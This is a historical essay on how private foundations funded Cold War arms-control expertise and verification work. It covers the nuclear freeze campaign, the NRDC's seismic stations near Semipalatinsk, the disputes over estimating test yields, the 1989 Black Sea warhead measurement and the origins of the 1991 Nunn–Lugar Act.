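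Carnegie also tried to educate people already in office. It paid the Aspen Institute, which organises seminars for leaders, to hold retreats and breakfasts where members of Congress met Soviet specialists and sometimes Soviet officials. Nearly 120 members eventually took part, according to *Carnegie Corporation and Russia* (2005), a review published by the foundation. Adam Stulberg, who wrote the review, had written other reports for Carnegie, and some of the review's claims are hard to check, such as that Reagan used the findings of Carnegie's study groups in speeches. Several senators did say that the Aspen meetings introduced them to experts they later felt able to call for advice.

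MacArthur followed in 1984. Ruth Adams gave away $133 million, or about $19 million a year and $200,000 per recipient. The money went to sociologists, anthropologists and literary scholars as well as the usual physicists and political scientists. Cornell had MacArthur fellowships for its graduate students for some 25 years. Several physicists with MacArthur support combined research with protest, and physicists at Cornell and Illinois organised a national boycott of Reagan's Star Wars programme. By 1987 more than half the physicists in the twenty leading American departments had pledged not to work on it.

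Experts also needed employers outside universities. According to a Carnegie Corporation of New York history, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace housed the young Arms Control Association for fourteen years from the early 1970s and provided a substantial part of the association's operating funds. The Endowment is a think tank that Andrew Carnegie founded separately from the Corporation.

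### The freeze and the money it did not have

A mass movement grew with little help from the large foundations, which were paying for experts. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, urged peace groups to campaign for both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Earlier campaigners had mostly asked only the United States to stop. In November 1980 a freeze proposal won in 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on it.

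The nuclear freeze movement drew nearly a million people to a rally in New York in June 1982, and that year voters in nine of the ten states with a freeze on the ballot approved it. The historian Lawrence Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that polls in 1983 found average support of 72 percent.

The campaign's national office had a budget of about $1.3 million a year and 25 paid staff, for a movement with 1,800 local chapters and at least 45,000 volunteers. That budget, some of which came from wealthy individuals rather than foundations, was about a fifteenth of what the MacArthur Foundation alone was soon spending each year on peace and security. Robert Kleidman, who was active in the campaign, found in *Volunteer Activism and Professionalism in Social Movement Organizations* (1994) that foundations and major donors began giving only after it had taken off. Their gifts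 fell sharply after Reagan won re-election in 1984.

The $7 million that the Philanthropy Roundtable attributes to Ford and two Rockefeller funds does not change this picture much, because it went to a range of anti-nuclear groups over eight years, most of them before the freeze campaign existed. In a 1988 survey of peace groups, half the larger ones were spending less than $85,000 a year, and half the smaller ones less than $6,250 (Colwell and Bond, *American Peace Movement Organizations*, 1994).

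Sally Lilienthal, a campaigner, started the Ploughshares Fund in 1981 to get more money to disarmament groups. According to the Philanthropy Roundtable, she argued that the threat of nuclear war "overshadows everything else" and wanted the fund to coordinate donations to these groups and guide their strategies. As a public charity, Ploughshares could also pay for some lobbying.

The freeze never became policy. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected a similar one. Wittner nevertheless credits the movement with changing Reagan's course. In April 1982, weeks after two senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In autumn 1983 he told Shultz that, if arms control remained an issue, "maybe I should go see Andropov", the Soviet leader, and propose abolishing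 nuclear weapons. Shultz, who thought this a bad idea, recorded the remark in his memoirs. His account is good evidence that public pressure was on Reagan's mind. It is weaker evidence that the movement caused the treaties, because Reagan had proposed deep cuts before the protests peaked, and nothing came of them until Gorbachev took power.

Jeffrey Knopf (2018) argues more narrowly, in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, that the freeze movement pushed the administration to negotiate earlier than it wanted, since it had planned to finish a large weapons programme before serious talks. In his account, protesters had little influence on the details once negotiations began, though sympathetic groups could help again when a treaty went to the Senate. If Knopf is right, officials and their expert advisers decided what to negotiate about, even though public pressure had brought the talks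 forward.

Success also caused problems for the movement. David Meyer, whose 1990 study Kleidman summarises, argues that sponsors linked to the Democratic Party pushed the campaign towards moderate demands and conventional politics. The campaign's staff then let politicians take over the issue, and many volunteers gradually left. Kleidman agrees in part but points out that outside money also let the national office do more for local groups.

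### Where the trained experts went

Antony Blinken, then a student journalist, reported in *The CSIA Seeks Stability at the K-School* (1982) that about 35 percent of the research fellows at Harvard's centre ended up in Washington, some on congressional staffs and others in the executive branch. Joseph Nye, a Harvard professor associated with the centre, joined the State Department in 1977 and chaired the government's main committee on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Albert Carnesale, the centre's associate director, became a State Department consultant. But Nye was already an established scholar, and Carnesale had helped negotiate SALT I before the centre opened, so neither man's career shows that the training worked.

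University centres could not control what their former fellows concluded, and the fellows did not always help a treaty through. Blinken gives the example of Steven Flanagan, who went from Harvard to the staff of the Senate intelligence committee. In 1979 the committee considered whether the United States could adequately verify SALT II, the successor to the 1972 agreement, and by Blinken's account it decided that the country could not.

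The centres' influence also depended on who was president. Doty told Blinken that little had happened in Washington on arms control under Reagan until shortly before they spoke. In such periods the centres gave experts a place to work until a friendlier administration took office. William Perry, for example, was a senior Pentagon official under Jimmy Carter, spent years at Stanford and returned to the Pentagon under Bill Clinton, becoming defence secretary in 1994. Rose Gottemoeller ran the Carnegie Endowment's Moscow office from 2006 to 2008 and became the chief American negotiator of New START in 2009.

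The results could take decades. In 1991, 18 years after Ford's first grant, Perry and the Harvard physicist Ashton Carter helped to prepare the law on securing Soviet weapons. Carter became defence secretary in 2015, 42 years after the grant. Some of the training also proved useful in ways nobody had planned. Carnegie's programme trained specialists on the Soviet Union shortly before it collapsed, and they had to apply their knowledge to its successor states.

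The Belfer Center's *Our History* counts more than 1,400 former faculty, fellows, students and staff in influential positions by 2023. But a centre that picks ambitious people from leading universities would have successful alumni even if it taught them nothing. A fair test would compare its fellows with applicants it almost accepted, and neither Blinken nor the centre makes that comparison. Doty and Michael Nacht, the centre's associate director, conceded in 1982 that it is often difficult to link a university centre to a specific policy. The grants probably increased the number of people who understood the subject, but it is unknown whether governments would have signed fewer or worse treaties without the grants.

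### The case against the experts

The charge that the agreements of the 1970s wrote the arms race into law goes back to Alva Myrdal, a Swedish disarmament negotiator. If she was right, foundations trained people to run a system they should have opposed. In 1970 The Harvard Crimson observed that Schelling and Halperin's work stayed within the limits of American arms policy.

Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard, goes further in the Harvard Gazette's *Cold War arms-control pioneers perhaps weren't peacemakers we thought they were* (2025), an interview about his book *Strange Stability*. Wilson argues that the leading scientific advisers represented weapons contractors and other military institutions, and used the idea of stability flexibly to justify policies they preferred for other reasons. He says they always called for more weapons research. They dismissed disarmament as impossible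 to verify, and as dangerous because the first country to rearm would have a great advantage. Wilson notes that this position on disarmament suited the organisations they worked for.

Verification does have to become much stricter as arsenals approach zero, even if that argument suits the experts who make it. If two countries have 1,000 warheads each, ten hidden ones hardly matter, but if both have none, a country that hides ten has a monopoly. The experts were also probably not the main obstacle to disarmament, since a much milder proposal failed in the Senate despite the support of 72 percent of Americans.

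Some of the scientists also lost opportunities by opposing weapons. Richard Nixon refused to appoint Franklin Long to head the National Science Foundation after learning that Long opposed missile defences, and the physicists who boycotted Star Wars turned down research money. These examples do not fit Wilson's account, but both come largely from Cornell, which received less than a seventh of what Ford gave Harvard in 1973.

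In *Why Arms Control?*, Jon Wolfsthal (2020) replies to the wider charge against the agreements by saying that they "arguably" kept the arms race from getting worse. That is hard to prove, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing after 1972. The better defence is that the ABM Treaty removed one reason for building still more weapons.

In *Foundations of the American Century* (2012), the political scientist Inderjeet Parmar criticises the donors themselves, arguing that Ford, Carnegie and Rockefeller built networks of experts that served American power abroad while presenting themselves as neutral. Some evidence supports this. Bundy had helped to expand the war in Vietnam before he ran Ford, and Carnegie's own 2005 review reports the criticism that its programmes were "top-heavy" and at times too close to liberal establishments. However, MacArthur funded Daniel Ellsberg and physicists who campaigned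 against a weapon that a president championed, which a donor serving the state would be unlikely to do.

Funders did limit what research they would support, however. In 2015 Judith Reppy of Cornell and Catherine Kelleher asked MacArthur to fund the continuation of their project on eliminating nuclear weapons, which had begun with a Carnegie grant. MacArthur's staff told them to change the subject to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers". Evangelista, a colleague of Reppy's, concludes that MacArthur would not then fund research aimed at abolishing nuclear weapons.

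## Monitoring Soviet nuclear tests with private money, 1986–1990

MacArthur and Carnegie were training experts in the 1980s, and they also helped pay for seismometers in the Soviet Union. In July 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group that often sued the US government, began recording ground vibrations near the main Soviet nuclear test site, at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. Khrushchev had offered Kennedy sealed seismic stations on Soviet soil in 1962, but the offer came to nothing.

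### The case against a test ban

In 1974 Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) reports that Nixon proposed 100 kilotons in Moscow, and that Kissinger raised the figure after learning overnight that the defence secretary insisted on at least 150. The US Senate did not consent to the treaty until 1990, but from 1976 both governments said they were keeping to the limit.

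The Reagan administration gave two main reasons for refusing to ban all tests. It said that the Soviet Union had probably already broken the 150-kiloton limit and that nobody could verify a complete ban. When Gorbachev stopped Soviet testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same, the administration declined. It also thought further limits on testing were against the national interest, so better monitoring could address only some of its objections.

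The doubts about a complete ban had a technical basis. A country can muffle a test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity, which spreads the pressure over a wider area of rock. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, estimated in *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) that muffling can make the signal 70 times weaker at low frequencies, but probably only seven to ten times weaker at high frequencies. Instruments that record high frequencies are therefore better at detecting a muffled test.

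The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that stations outside the Soviet Union could monitor tests above 10 kilotons. Between about 2 and 10 kilotons, seismologists would need stations inside the country and special rules for large industrial blasts, which look much like small nuclear tests. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, the office found no convincing evidence that seismologists could confidently identify a muffled test. The administration was therefore right that nobody could promise to catch every violation of a complete ban, but its claim that the Soviet Union had cheated on the 150-kiloton limit was much weaker.

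### From magnitude to kilotons

Seismologists infer the yield of a test, the energy it releases, from the size of the waves it sends through the earth. They express this size as a magnitude, m, which rises with the logarithm of the yield, Y, in kilotons:

m = a + b log Y

They find a and b by plotting explosions whose yields they already know. For the US government, these were mostly its own tests in Nevada. The government kept its constants secret, but *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) gives a formula for large explosions at the Nevada site. Written in the form above, that formula has a = 3.96 and b = 0.8.

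Suppose a Soviet test has a magnitude of 6.1. Subtracting 3.96 leaves 2.14, and dividing by 0.8 gives 2.675, the logarithm of about 470. The Nevada formula therefore gives a yield of about 470 kilotons, more than three times the limit.

But the Nevada formula does not fit Kazakhstan. The rock deep under Nevada is hot and perhaps partly molten, and it absorbs much of the energy in the waves that seismologists usually measure. The rock under Semipalatinsk is old, cold and solid and transmits them well, so the same bomb produces a larger magnitude there. Seismologists correct for this by subtracting a fixed amount, which they call the bias, from the Soviet magnitude before they convert it to a yield. The estimated yield depends heavily on how much they subtract.

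| Amount subtracted from magnitude 6.1 | Inferred yield |
|---|---|
| Nothing | about 470 kilotons |
| 0.2, which the US government adopted in 1977 | about 270 kilotons |
| 0.35, in calculations that the Office of Technology Assessment published | about 170 kilotons |
| 0.45, which Evernden and Marsh preferred for Semipalatinsk | about 130 kilotons |

The government's correction makes this test a flagrant violation, while the largest correction makes it legal. The government had reason to know that its figure was too small. In 1965 it had exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island, and the Nevada formula had put the yield at 300 kilotons. In 1977 an Air Force review panel accepted that Soviet magnitudes needed correcting, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. That caution is understandable in an intelligence agency,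 but it made Soviet tests close to the limit likely to look like violations.

Evernden and Marsh checked the correction against a second kind of wave, which travels along the earth's surface and mostly avoids the hot rock. For 33 Soviet tests, the Nevada formula gave yields three to four times as large as the surface waves did. Subtracting 0.45 from the Semipalatinsk magnitudes made the two methods roughly agree. The five largest tests still came out at 155 to 195 kilotons, above the 150-kiloton limit, but small errors in the formula or differences in the rock could explain the excess.

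The measurements were also subject to random error. The government described its method as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 out of 100 measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A Pentagon official told Congress in 1987 that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore be as large as 300. But van der Vink and Paine put the chance that a 300-kiloton test would measure 150 or less at one in 40. Such a test would be equally likely to measure more than 600. If the errors were independent, the chance that three such tests would all measure within the legal limit would be one in 64,000.

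The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the Soviet tests were consistent with a 150-kiloton limit. With a correction smaller than 0.35, about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests appeared to exceed it, but so did about as many American tests when seismologists measured them in the same way. Gregory van der Vink directed that study, and Christopher Paine worked for the NRDC, so their later article is not independent of the study or the NRDC. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory's evidence is stronger because the laboratory designed American nuclear weapons and had no stake in a test ban. One of its managers told the Senate in February 1987 that its statistics also pointed to Soviet compliance. The NRDC's stations had produced little data by then, so seismologists were already winning this argument without them.

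### An environmental group goes to Moscow

Thomas Cochran, an NRDC physicist, came to test monitoring through a Ford Foundation grant that paid him and the military analyst William Arkin to compile reference books on nuclear weapons in the early 1980s. While trying to count secret American tests, Cochran realised that private seismometers outside the Nevada site could detect them. He thought no one would fund a project that seemed to favour Moscow, so a colleague suggested putting stations in both countries. Cochran gave this account forty years later in Columbia University's *Interview with Thomas B. Cochran* (2026).

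In January 1986 Cochran drafted identical letters to Reagan and Gorbachev asking for permission. A Soviet diplomat in Washington insisted that the letters also call on Reagan to stop testing, which ended the plan. Cochran then turned to Americans who already knew Soviet scientists through earlier dialogues. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists invited him to a meeting with a Soviet delegation in Virginia, where the physicist Frank von Hippel was also a guest. Soon afterwards von Hippel went to Moscow and met Yevgeny Velikhov, the Gorbachev adviser who had attended Pugwash conferences. Velikhov agreed to hold a workshop on verification in May.

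Before leaving for Moscow, Cochran and Adrian DeWind, the NRDC's chairman, briefed the State Department. Its deputy secretary replied with a reminder of American policy but did not tell them to stay home. On 28 May 1986, DeWind and Velikhov signed an agreement to set up three seismic stations around each country's main test site. In a talk the following year, *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project*, Cochran (1987) said that Velikhov had government approval for the basic idea by the time he signed. In the Columbia University interview, however, Cochran recalled that Velikhov had gone ahead without all the permissions he needed and never got them.

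The difference matters for judging how much the scientists did themselves, and events in July support the later version. When the Americans arrived in Moscow with 20 tons of equipment, Soviet officials told them they could not go to the site. The two sides resolved this with a memorandum stating that the project did not need to record nuclear tests. The first station opened at Karkaralinsk on 9 July, and two more were running at Bayanaul and Karasu by the end of August. All three were within about 200 kilometres of the test site.

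Velikhov had wanted the Americans back within a month. Cochran said in his 1987 talk that the NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks. In 2026 he recalled leaving a meeting of funders in New York with half a million dollars from each of three foundations, or $1.5 million in total. *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program* (1987), an article about the stations, lists the main donors as MacArthur, Carnegie, the Ploughshares Fund, the W. Alton Jones Foundation, the J. M. Kaplan Fund, the Columbia Foundation and one anonymous donor.

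The NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) estimated the NRDC's first-year cost at $2.4 million. That was about an eighth of what MacArthur alone was spending each year on peace and security. The figure leaves out much of the project's cost, because the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the first instruments and Soviet crews drilled the boreholes, built the vaults and laid the power lines.

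The main advantage of private money was speed. Foundations could decide in days, whereas an American agency would have needed approval from an administration that opposed a test ban.

### The dispute over Nevada

The Soviet scientists had more trouble reaching Nevada than the Americans had reaching Kazakhstan. The Reagan administration would not let them visit the proposed stations unless they first watched a nuclear explosion and a demonstration of CORRTEX, its preferred method of measuring yields. In this method, a crew lowers an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and scientists calculate the yield from the wave's speed.

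The administration wanted both countries to use CORRTEX to check the 150-kiloton limit. It claimed that CORRTEX could measure large tests to within about 30 percent, but the Office of Technology Assessment judged that seismology could do as well once scientists had calibrated the Soviet site. CORRTEX also needs a crew beside the bomb before it goes off, so it cannot detect a secret test. Some officials seem to have liked it for that reason. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, wrote in 1988 that the more time the two countries spent on such methods, "the easier it will be to stave off demands" for a complete ban. Gaffney was arguing against a ban, which makes his account more credible.

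Soviet officials refused to let the seismologists attend the demonstration. In November 1986 the Soviet team came to the United States for a week and, working in California, helped choose the Nevada sites from slides, maps and rock samples. The administration set the same conditions when the NRDC invited Soviet scientists again in early 1987, so American seismologists installed temporary instruments without them. Cochran complained that Americans had more freedom to do research in the Soviet Union than their Soviet colleagues had in the United States. The NRDC reported, however, that some administration officials had quietly helped the project.

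Soviet secrecy interfered more with the measurements. From February 1987, when the Soviet Union resumed testing, an officer flew to each station a few days before every test and sealed the instruments, so the three private stations never recorded the tests the two governments were arguing about. In the first two months the stations were off about half the time.

Recordings made near Semipalatinsk could still help correct yield estimates for Soviet tests, because a seismic wave loses as much strength travelling from Nevada to Kazakhstan as it does in the other direction. An American test of known yield, recorded near Semipalatinsk, therefore showed how far to adjust estimates for Soviet tests recorded in Nevada. Cochran said in April 1987 that the first results were consistent with Soviet compliance.

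In September 1987 the scientists set off three chemical explosions near the Soviet test site, two of 10 tons and one of 20. A muffled one-kiloton nuclear test would make a signal of about the same size. The stations picked up strong signals, including the high frequencies that are hardest to muffle. An earthquake struck near New Zealand shortly before one of the explosions, and the seismologists could easily tell the two signals apart.

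Charles Archambeau, the project's chief seismologist, concluded that stations could detect such a test across more than three million square kilometres (*Nuclear Test Ban Verification Agreements Yield New Seismic Data*, Physics Today, 1987). The Office of Technology Assessment was more cautious. Seismologists agreed that high-frequency data were useful but disagreed about how far results from one corner of Kazakhstan applied to the whole Soviet Union. Detecting a signal is also easier than proving that it came from a bomb rather than a quarry blast.

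Three members of Congress and a group of reporters visited the stations, and Velikhov then took them to a half-built radar near Krasnoyarsk that Washington had called a breach of the ABM Treaty. The visitors agreed that the radar would break the treaty if the Soviet Union finished it, but they doubted the Pentagon's claim that it could direct a missile defence. Moscow abandoned the radar a couple of years later. The visa dispute had ended by April 1988, when the NRDC had three stations around the Nevada site and Velikhov came to see a similar set of explosions.

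### A warhead off Yalta

On the flight back from Nevada, Cochran and Velikhov decided to work next on nuclear weapons at sea. Cruise missiles on ships were a difficult subject in the START negotiations. The US Navy wanted to keep its nuclear ones, and critics of a ban said nobody could verify it. In December 1987 the two governments had agreed to run experiments on the problem, but they had not run any.

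*The Black Sea Experiment* (Cochran 2011) describes how five American scientists boarded the Soviet cruiser *Slava* off Yalta on 5 July 1989. The Soviet navy had removed all but one of the missiles from the ship's 16 launch tubes, and the remaining missile carried a nuclear warhead. The Americans placed a detector about 70 centimetres from the warhead. Uranium and plutonium give off gamma rays of characteristic energies, which the detector could distinguish. A KGB officer stood over the scientists to enforce a ten-minute limit, but they also recorded while setting up and calibrating the instrument. They collected about 24 minutes of data and confirmed that the warhead contained plutonium.

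Soviet scientists had a better method for searching a ship from a distance. They flew helicopters with neutron detectors past the *Slava* and detected the warhead from about 70 metres away. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 2009) describes the equipment as a naval system. Cochran later learned that the Soviets had used it to spy on American ships.

The experiment also confirmed the known limits of such detectors. The warhead was unshielded, and a country that wanted to hide one could surround it with material that absorbs the radiation. Cochran admitted in the Columbia University interview that he had known beforehand that the method could not verify a ban. The measurement also risked revealing military secrets, a problem that people who design checks on AI agreements face too. The American team thought so short a measurement would reveal nothing sensitive about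 the warhead's design, but Russian weapons laboratories disagreed, and scientists at Livermore used the data to work out roughly what type of warhead it was.

Cochran thought the demonstration mattered more than the physics. He argued that policymakers ignore reports but notice a demonstration with reporters and politicians watching. The policy record supports him only modestly. In November 1989 he wrote to General Colin Powell, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggesting that both countries take short-range nuclear weapons off their surface ships. Powell rejected the idea, partly because nobody had found an effective way to verify it. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush removed the weapons anyway, and Gorbachev followed within days. Neither asked for verification. The failed coup in Moscow that August explains the timing much better than the experiment two years earlier.

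John Holdren doubted that anyone else would have funded the Black Sea project. He was probably right, since the US government had opposed the experiment, according to Cochran (1989). The strongest Soviet support came from Gorbachev. Years later, the head of a Soviet weapons laboratory told von Hippel that he had strenuously objected to supplying the warhead, but Gorbachev had ordered the military to do it.

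### From private stations to official ones

On 8 August 1986, a month after the first station opened, the House of Representatives passed its first binding moratorium on nuclear testing, which would have cut off money for all but the smallest tests for one year. The NRDC credits its project for the vote, saying that key moderates, including Les Aspin, saw the project as a possible sign that Soviet attitudes to verification had changed. The timing fits, but the NRDC wrote this account itself, three months after the vote. The House had passed a nuclear freeze resolution in 1983, so many members were already sympathetic. The moratorium never took effect, because House and Senate negotiators dropped it just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October.

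In September 1987 the two governments agreed to resume talks on testing. They would first improve verification of the 150-kiloton limit, then discuss lower limits, and eventually end testing. The Reagan administration had previously refused to discuss a complete ban as long as the United States relied on nuclear weapons. Physics Today suggested that the NRDC project "may have helped" bring about the change. However, the order of the talks was the administration's own, and Moscow had previously resisted it. A Soviet official told Paine in 1990 that his government had stopped pressing for a ban because it did not want to offend Washington while seeking cuts in strategic and conventional forces.

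The official Joint Verification Experiment followed in 1988. Scientists from each country measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site using CORRTEX, the Reagan administration's method. Reagan had invited Soviet experts to Nevada to see CORRTEX in April 1986, a month before the NRDC signed its agreement. The interviewer in the Columbia University conversation, who had served in the Reagan White House, therefore gave the private project too much credit in calling the experiment "sort of an outgrowth" of the NRDC's work.

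The results were awkward for CORRTEX's supporters. According to figures in the Washington Post, CORRTEX put the American explosion at 155 to 163 kilotons, above the legal limit. Soviet seismologists, using distant stations that American officials had called unreliable, reported 140 kilotons. Van der Vink and Paine point out that the CORRTEX reading was within the method's normal error, but the same reasoning applied to the Soviet tests that Washington had called likely violations.

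The new protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate approved in September 1990, included two sites from the private project. Cochran (1990) explains in *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* that the protocol gave equal weight to CORRTEX and seismology. It also named three seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, at Arti, Obninsk and Novosibirsk, that American scientists could use to measure tests. The NRDC and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had extended their work to Arti and Obninsk, among other sites, under a second agreement in June 1987. These stations were more than 1,000 kilometres from Semipalatinsk, and the Soviet government allowed them to record its tests.

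The protocol had little practical value. Cochran himself told the Senate that the extra accuracy was unnecessary for national security. In the 14 years before ratification, the United States set off about 220 underground explosions and the Soviet Union about 278. Nearly all of them were legal under the treaty, so a better check on the limit would not have prevented them.

The Soviet government had already accepted foreign instruments in principle before the NRDC became involved. In 1979 it agreed to an American proposal for a seismic station at Obninsk, but the Carter administration withdrew the offer after the invasion of Afghanistan. Before the NRDC's scientists arrived, Gorbachev had also announced that verification would not be an obstacle to a test ban. Cochran recalled that Velikhov used their visits to promote Gorbachev's policy of openness. By 1986 the US government was not taking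 part, and the foundations paid a private group to take its place.

The government took over within two years. In July 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install 12 stations in the Soviet Union. The White House rejected the plan, although officials were complaining that seismologists had no data from Soviet territory. In April 1988 the survey and IRIS, a consortium of American universities, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy. According to van der Vink and Paine, IRIS negotiated it because the NRDC's stations had proved that the Soviet government would now allow such instruments. Van der Vink was well placed to know, since he worked for IRIS. Paine, then an aide to Senator Edward Kennedy, drafted legislation that put the project on the federal budget.

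By 1993 the joint programme planned about 20 stations across the former Soviet Union. Cochran told the Senate in 1990 that running the network for a year cost a fraction of what a single CORRTEX measurement did. The network might have been built without the NRDC, since IRIS had proposed a worldwide network in 1984 and Soviet scientists became much easier to work with after 1989. The private project probably brought it forward by a few years. That is a good return on a few million dollars, though it mattered less for arms control than a ban on testing would have.

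The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has still not entered into force, provides for a global monitoring network with seismic stations on Russian territory. The NRDC's project set a precedent for such stations, but the network also grew out of other work. Government experts meeting in Geneva had begun exchanging seismic data in 1984, two years before the project's first station in Kazakhstan.

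van der Vink and Paine argue that monitoring was never the main obstacle to a ban, because successive American administrations wanted to go on testing. If they are right, the private stations could take away an excuse but could not supply the will to stop. Congress finally imposed a nine-month moratorium in September 1992, six years after the House first voted for one. By then the Soviet Union had dissolved and Russia had stopped testing, so the bill's supporters no longer had to win an argument about Soviet cheating.

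## Securing Soviet weapons: the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991 and the private gifts that followed

The Soviet collapse ended the argument about cheating on test limits, but it left some 27,000 nuclear weapons in a country that was breaking apart. Ukraine and Kazakhstan were about to inherit the third- and fourth-largest arsenals in the world, and Belarus the eighth. Many weapons scientists would soon go months without pay, and governments that wanted a bomb might try to hire them. In December 1991 Congress let the Pentagon spend part of its budget on helping the Soviet Union secure and destroy the weapons. The law became known as the Nunn–Lugar Act, after Senators Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat, and Richard Lugar, an Indiana Republican.

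Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Investments in Nuclear Security* says that a report funded by Carnegie grants "led to the development of" the Act. That overstates Carnegie's role, because Nunn had proposed much the same thing before the report reached the Senate. But the path from grant to law is unusually well documented. *Nunn-Lugar Report* (Soskis, 2013), a review of the evidence on what philanthropy contributed, found the question of impact better answered here than in the other cases Soskis had come across.

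### What the grants paid for

Between December 1984 and December 1989, MacArthur made seven grants to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. The last was for $5 million over five years. Brookings combined it with money from Carnegie and its own endowment to develop an approach that John Steinbruner, its head of foreign policy studies, and his colleagues called cooperative security. Under this approach, the United States and the Soviet Union would reduce their arsenals together and be open with each other about how they guarded their nuclear technology.

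Carnegie then supported a consortium of Brookings, Harvard's arms control centre (which Ford had helped to found), a similar centre at Stanford, the Carnegie Endowment and a Moscow institute that studied the United States and Canada. William Perry's team at Stanford looked at whether the Soviet arms industry could help revive the civilian economy, and Ashton Carter's team at Harvard studied what would happen to the warheads if the Soviet Union fell apart.

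Carter's team finished its study, *Soviet Nuclear Fission* (Carter, Miller and colleagues, 1991), in November 1991. The study described how revolution, the secession of republics or general disorder could break the already weak Soviet system for controlling nuclear weapons. Weapons, or the material or knowledge to make them, could then fall into dangerous hands. The study recommended that the United States pay for a programme to help whatever states emerged. Carter recalled in 2005 that the team "had the study but not yet the audience."

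MacArthur's part in the Act is harder to trace than Carnegie's. Nunn said that Carnegie had financed the Harvard study, while Soskis credits both foundations with the task force behind it. Steinbruner, Carter and Perry, with money from both foundations, set out cooperative security in a book that appeared in 1992, after the Act had passed. MacArthur's $5 million probably helped most by keeping Steinbruner's team working on the subject. MacArthur's claim to have supported the thinking behind the Act rests largely on people whom Carnegie was also funding.

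### Where Nunn got the idea

In 1975 Nunn toured American nuclear bases in Germany, where a guard slipped him a note asking him to come to the barracks. He went, and heard that some of the men guarding the weapons were on drugs. In the early 1980s he asked the head of the Strategic Air Command whether each superpower could tell where a single nuclear strike had come from. After six months, the general's staff reported that the American ability was fair and the Soviet one much worse. If a Chinese submarine had fired on the Soviet Union, Soviet leaders might have blamed the United States. Nunn concluded that Americans would be safer if Soviet warning systems worked better, and the Act applied the same reasoning to the guarding of Soviet warheads.

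At a White House forum in 1995, Nunn recalled being in Budapest in August 1991 when Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Gorbachev. He was meeting Soviet lawmakers at an Aspen Institute conference that Carnegie had sponsored, and another participant invited him on to Moscow. Nunn said that a few days after Gorbachev was released from house arrest, he pressed him about who had controlled the nuclear weapons during that time and got glib answers. Nunn flew home convinced that the Soviet Union was finished and that its weapons were an American problem.

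Twenty years later, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Nuclear Threat Initiative* (2011), Nunn called the Budapest meeting the catalyst for the law. By then he had served on Carnegie's board, and the foundation was giving money to an organisation he ran. His 1995 account, given while he was still a senator, is better evidence, and it does not mention Budapest. As chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee in 1991, Nunn could have gone to Moscow without a foundation's help, though he might not have gone that week.

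### November 1991, day by day

A week after the coup, Les Aspin, Nunn's counterpart in the House of Representatives, had proposed $1 billion in humanitarian aid for the Soviet Union. The two men combined their ideas while House and Senate negotiators were reconciling the two chambers' defence bills. The package included food, money to convert arms factories, environmental clean-up, housing and training for retired missile officers, and help with moving, storing and dismantling nuclear and chemical weapons.

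Neither chamber had voted on any part of the plan, and Nunn later admitted that this gave opponents a fair complaint. Polls showed that Americans opposed direct aid to the Soviet Union, and the White House gave little support. Some senators told Nunn they could not defend the plan in a one-minute sound bite. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on 13 November. The House passed the rest of the defence bill by 329 votes to 82 on 18 November, according to its *Roll Call 400* (1991).

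Meanwhile, Soviet visitors had been asking for help. Around 24 October Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister of atomic energy, told a group of senators who followed arms control that his country lacked the money and buildings to store and dismantle its warheads, and asked, "Can you help?" Alexander Yakovlev, an adviser to Gorbachev, also came to Washington, as did Andrei Kokoshin and Sergei Rogov, analysts from the Moscow institute in Carnegie's consortium.

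On 19 November David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, brought Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter briefed them on the Harvard study and learned that the senators' aides were working on a similar plan. After the meeting, Carter stayed to start drafting a new bill with three of the aides, Robert Bell, Kenneth Myers and Richard Combs.

Two days later the senators invited 16 colleagues from both parties to breakfast, and Carter repeated the briefing. The group settled on $500 million for destroying weapons and $200 million for humanitarian aid. On 22 November Nunn and Lugar argued for the plan in the Washington Post.

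The Senate approved the weapons money by 86 to 8 on 25 November, six days after the first briefing, according to its own list of votes. Carter and Perry's 1999 book gives the date as 28 November, Thanksgiving Day. Senators attached the plan to a bill about sending tanks to NATO allies, according to the text of the *Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991*. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Votes $700 Million for Soviet Aid* reported that the money was to come from the existing defence budget and take at most one-sixth of one percent of it. President Bush signed the law on 12 December, with $400 million for the weapons work.

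### What turned the Senate

In mid-November the Senate would not accept aid to the Soviet Union. Less than two weeks later, after Carter had briefed the senators, it voted for such aid by more than ten to one. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen senators change their minds so abruptly. Admirers of the foundations treat the earlier, failed plan as a rough control for the effect of the briefing.

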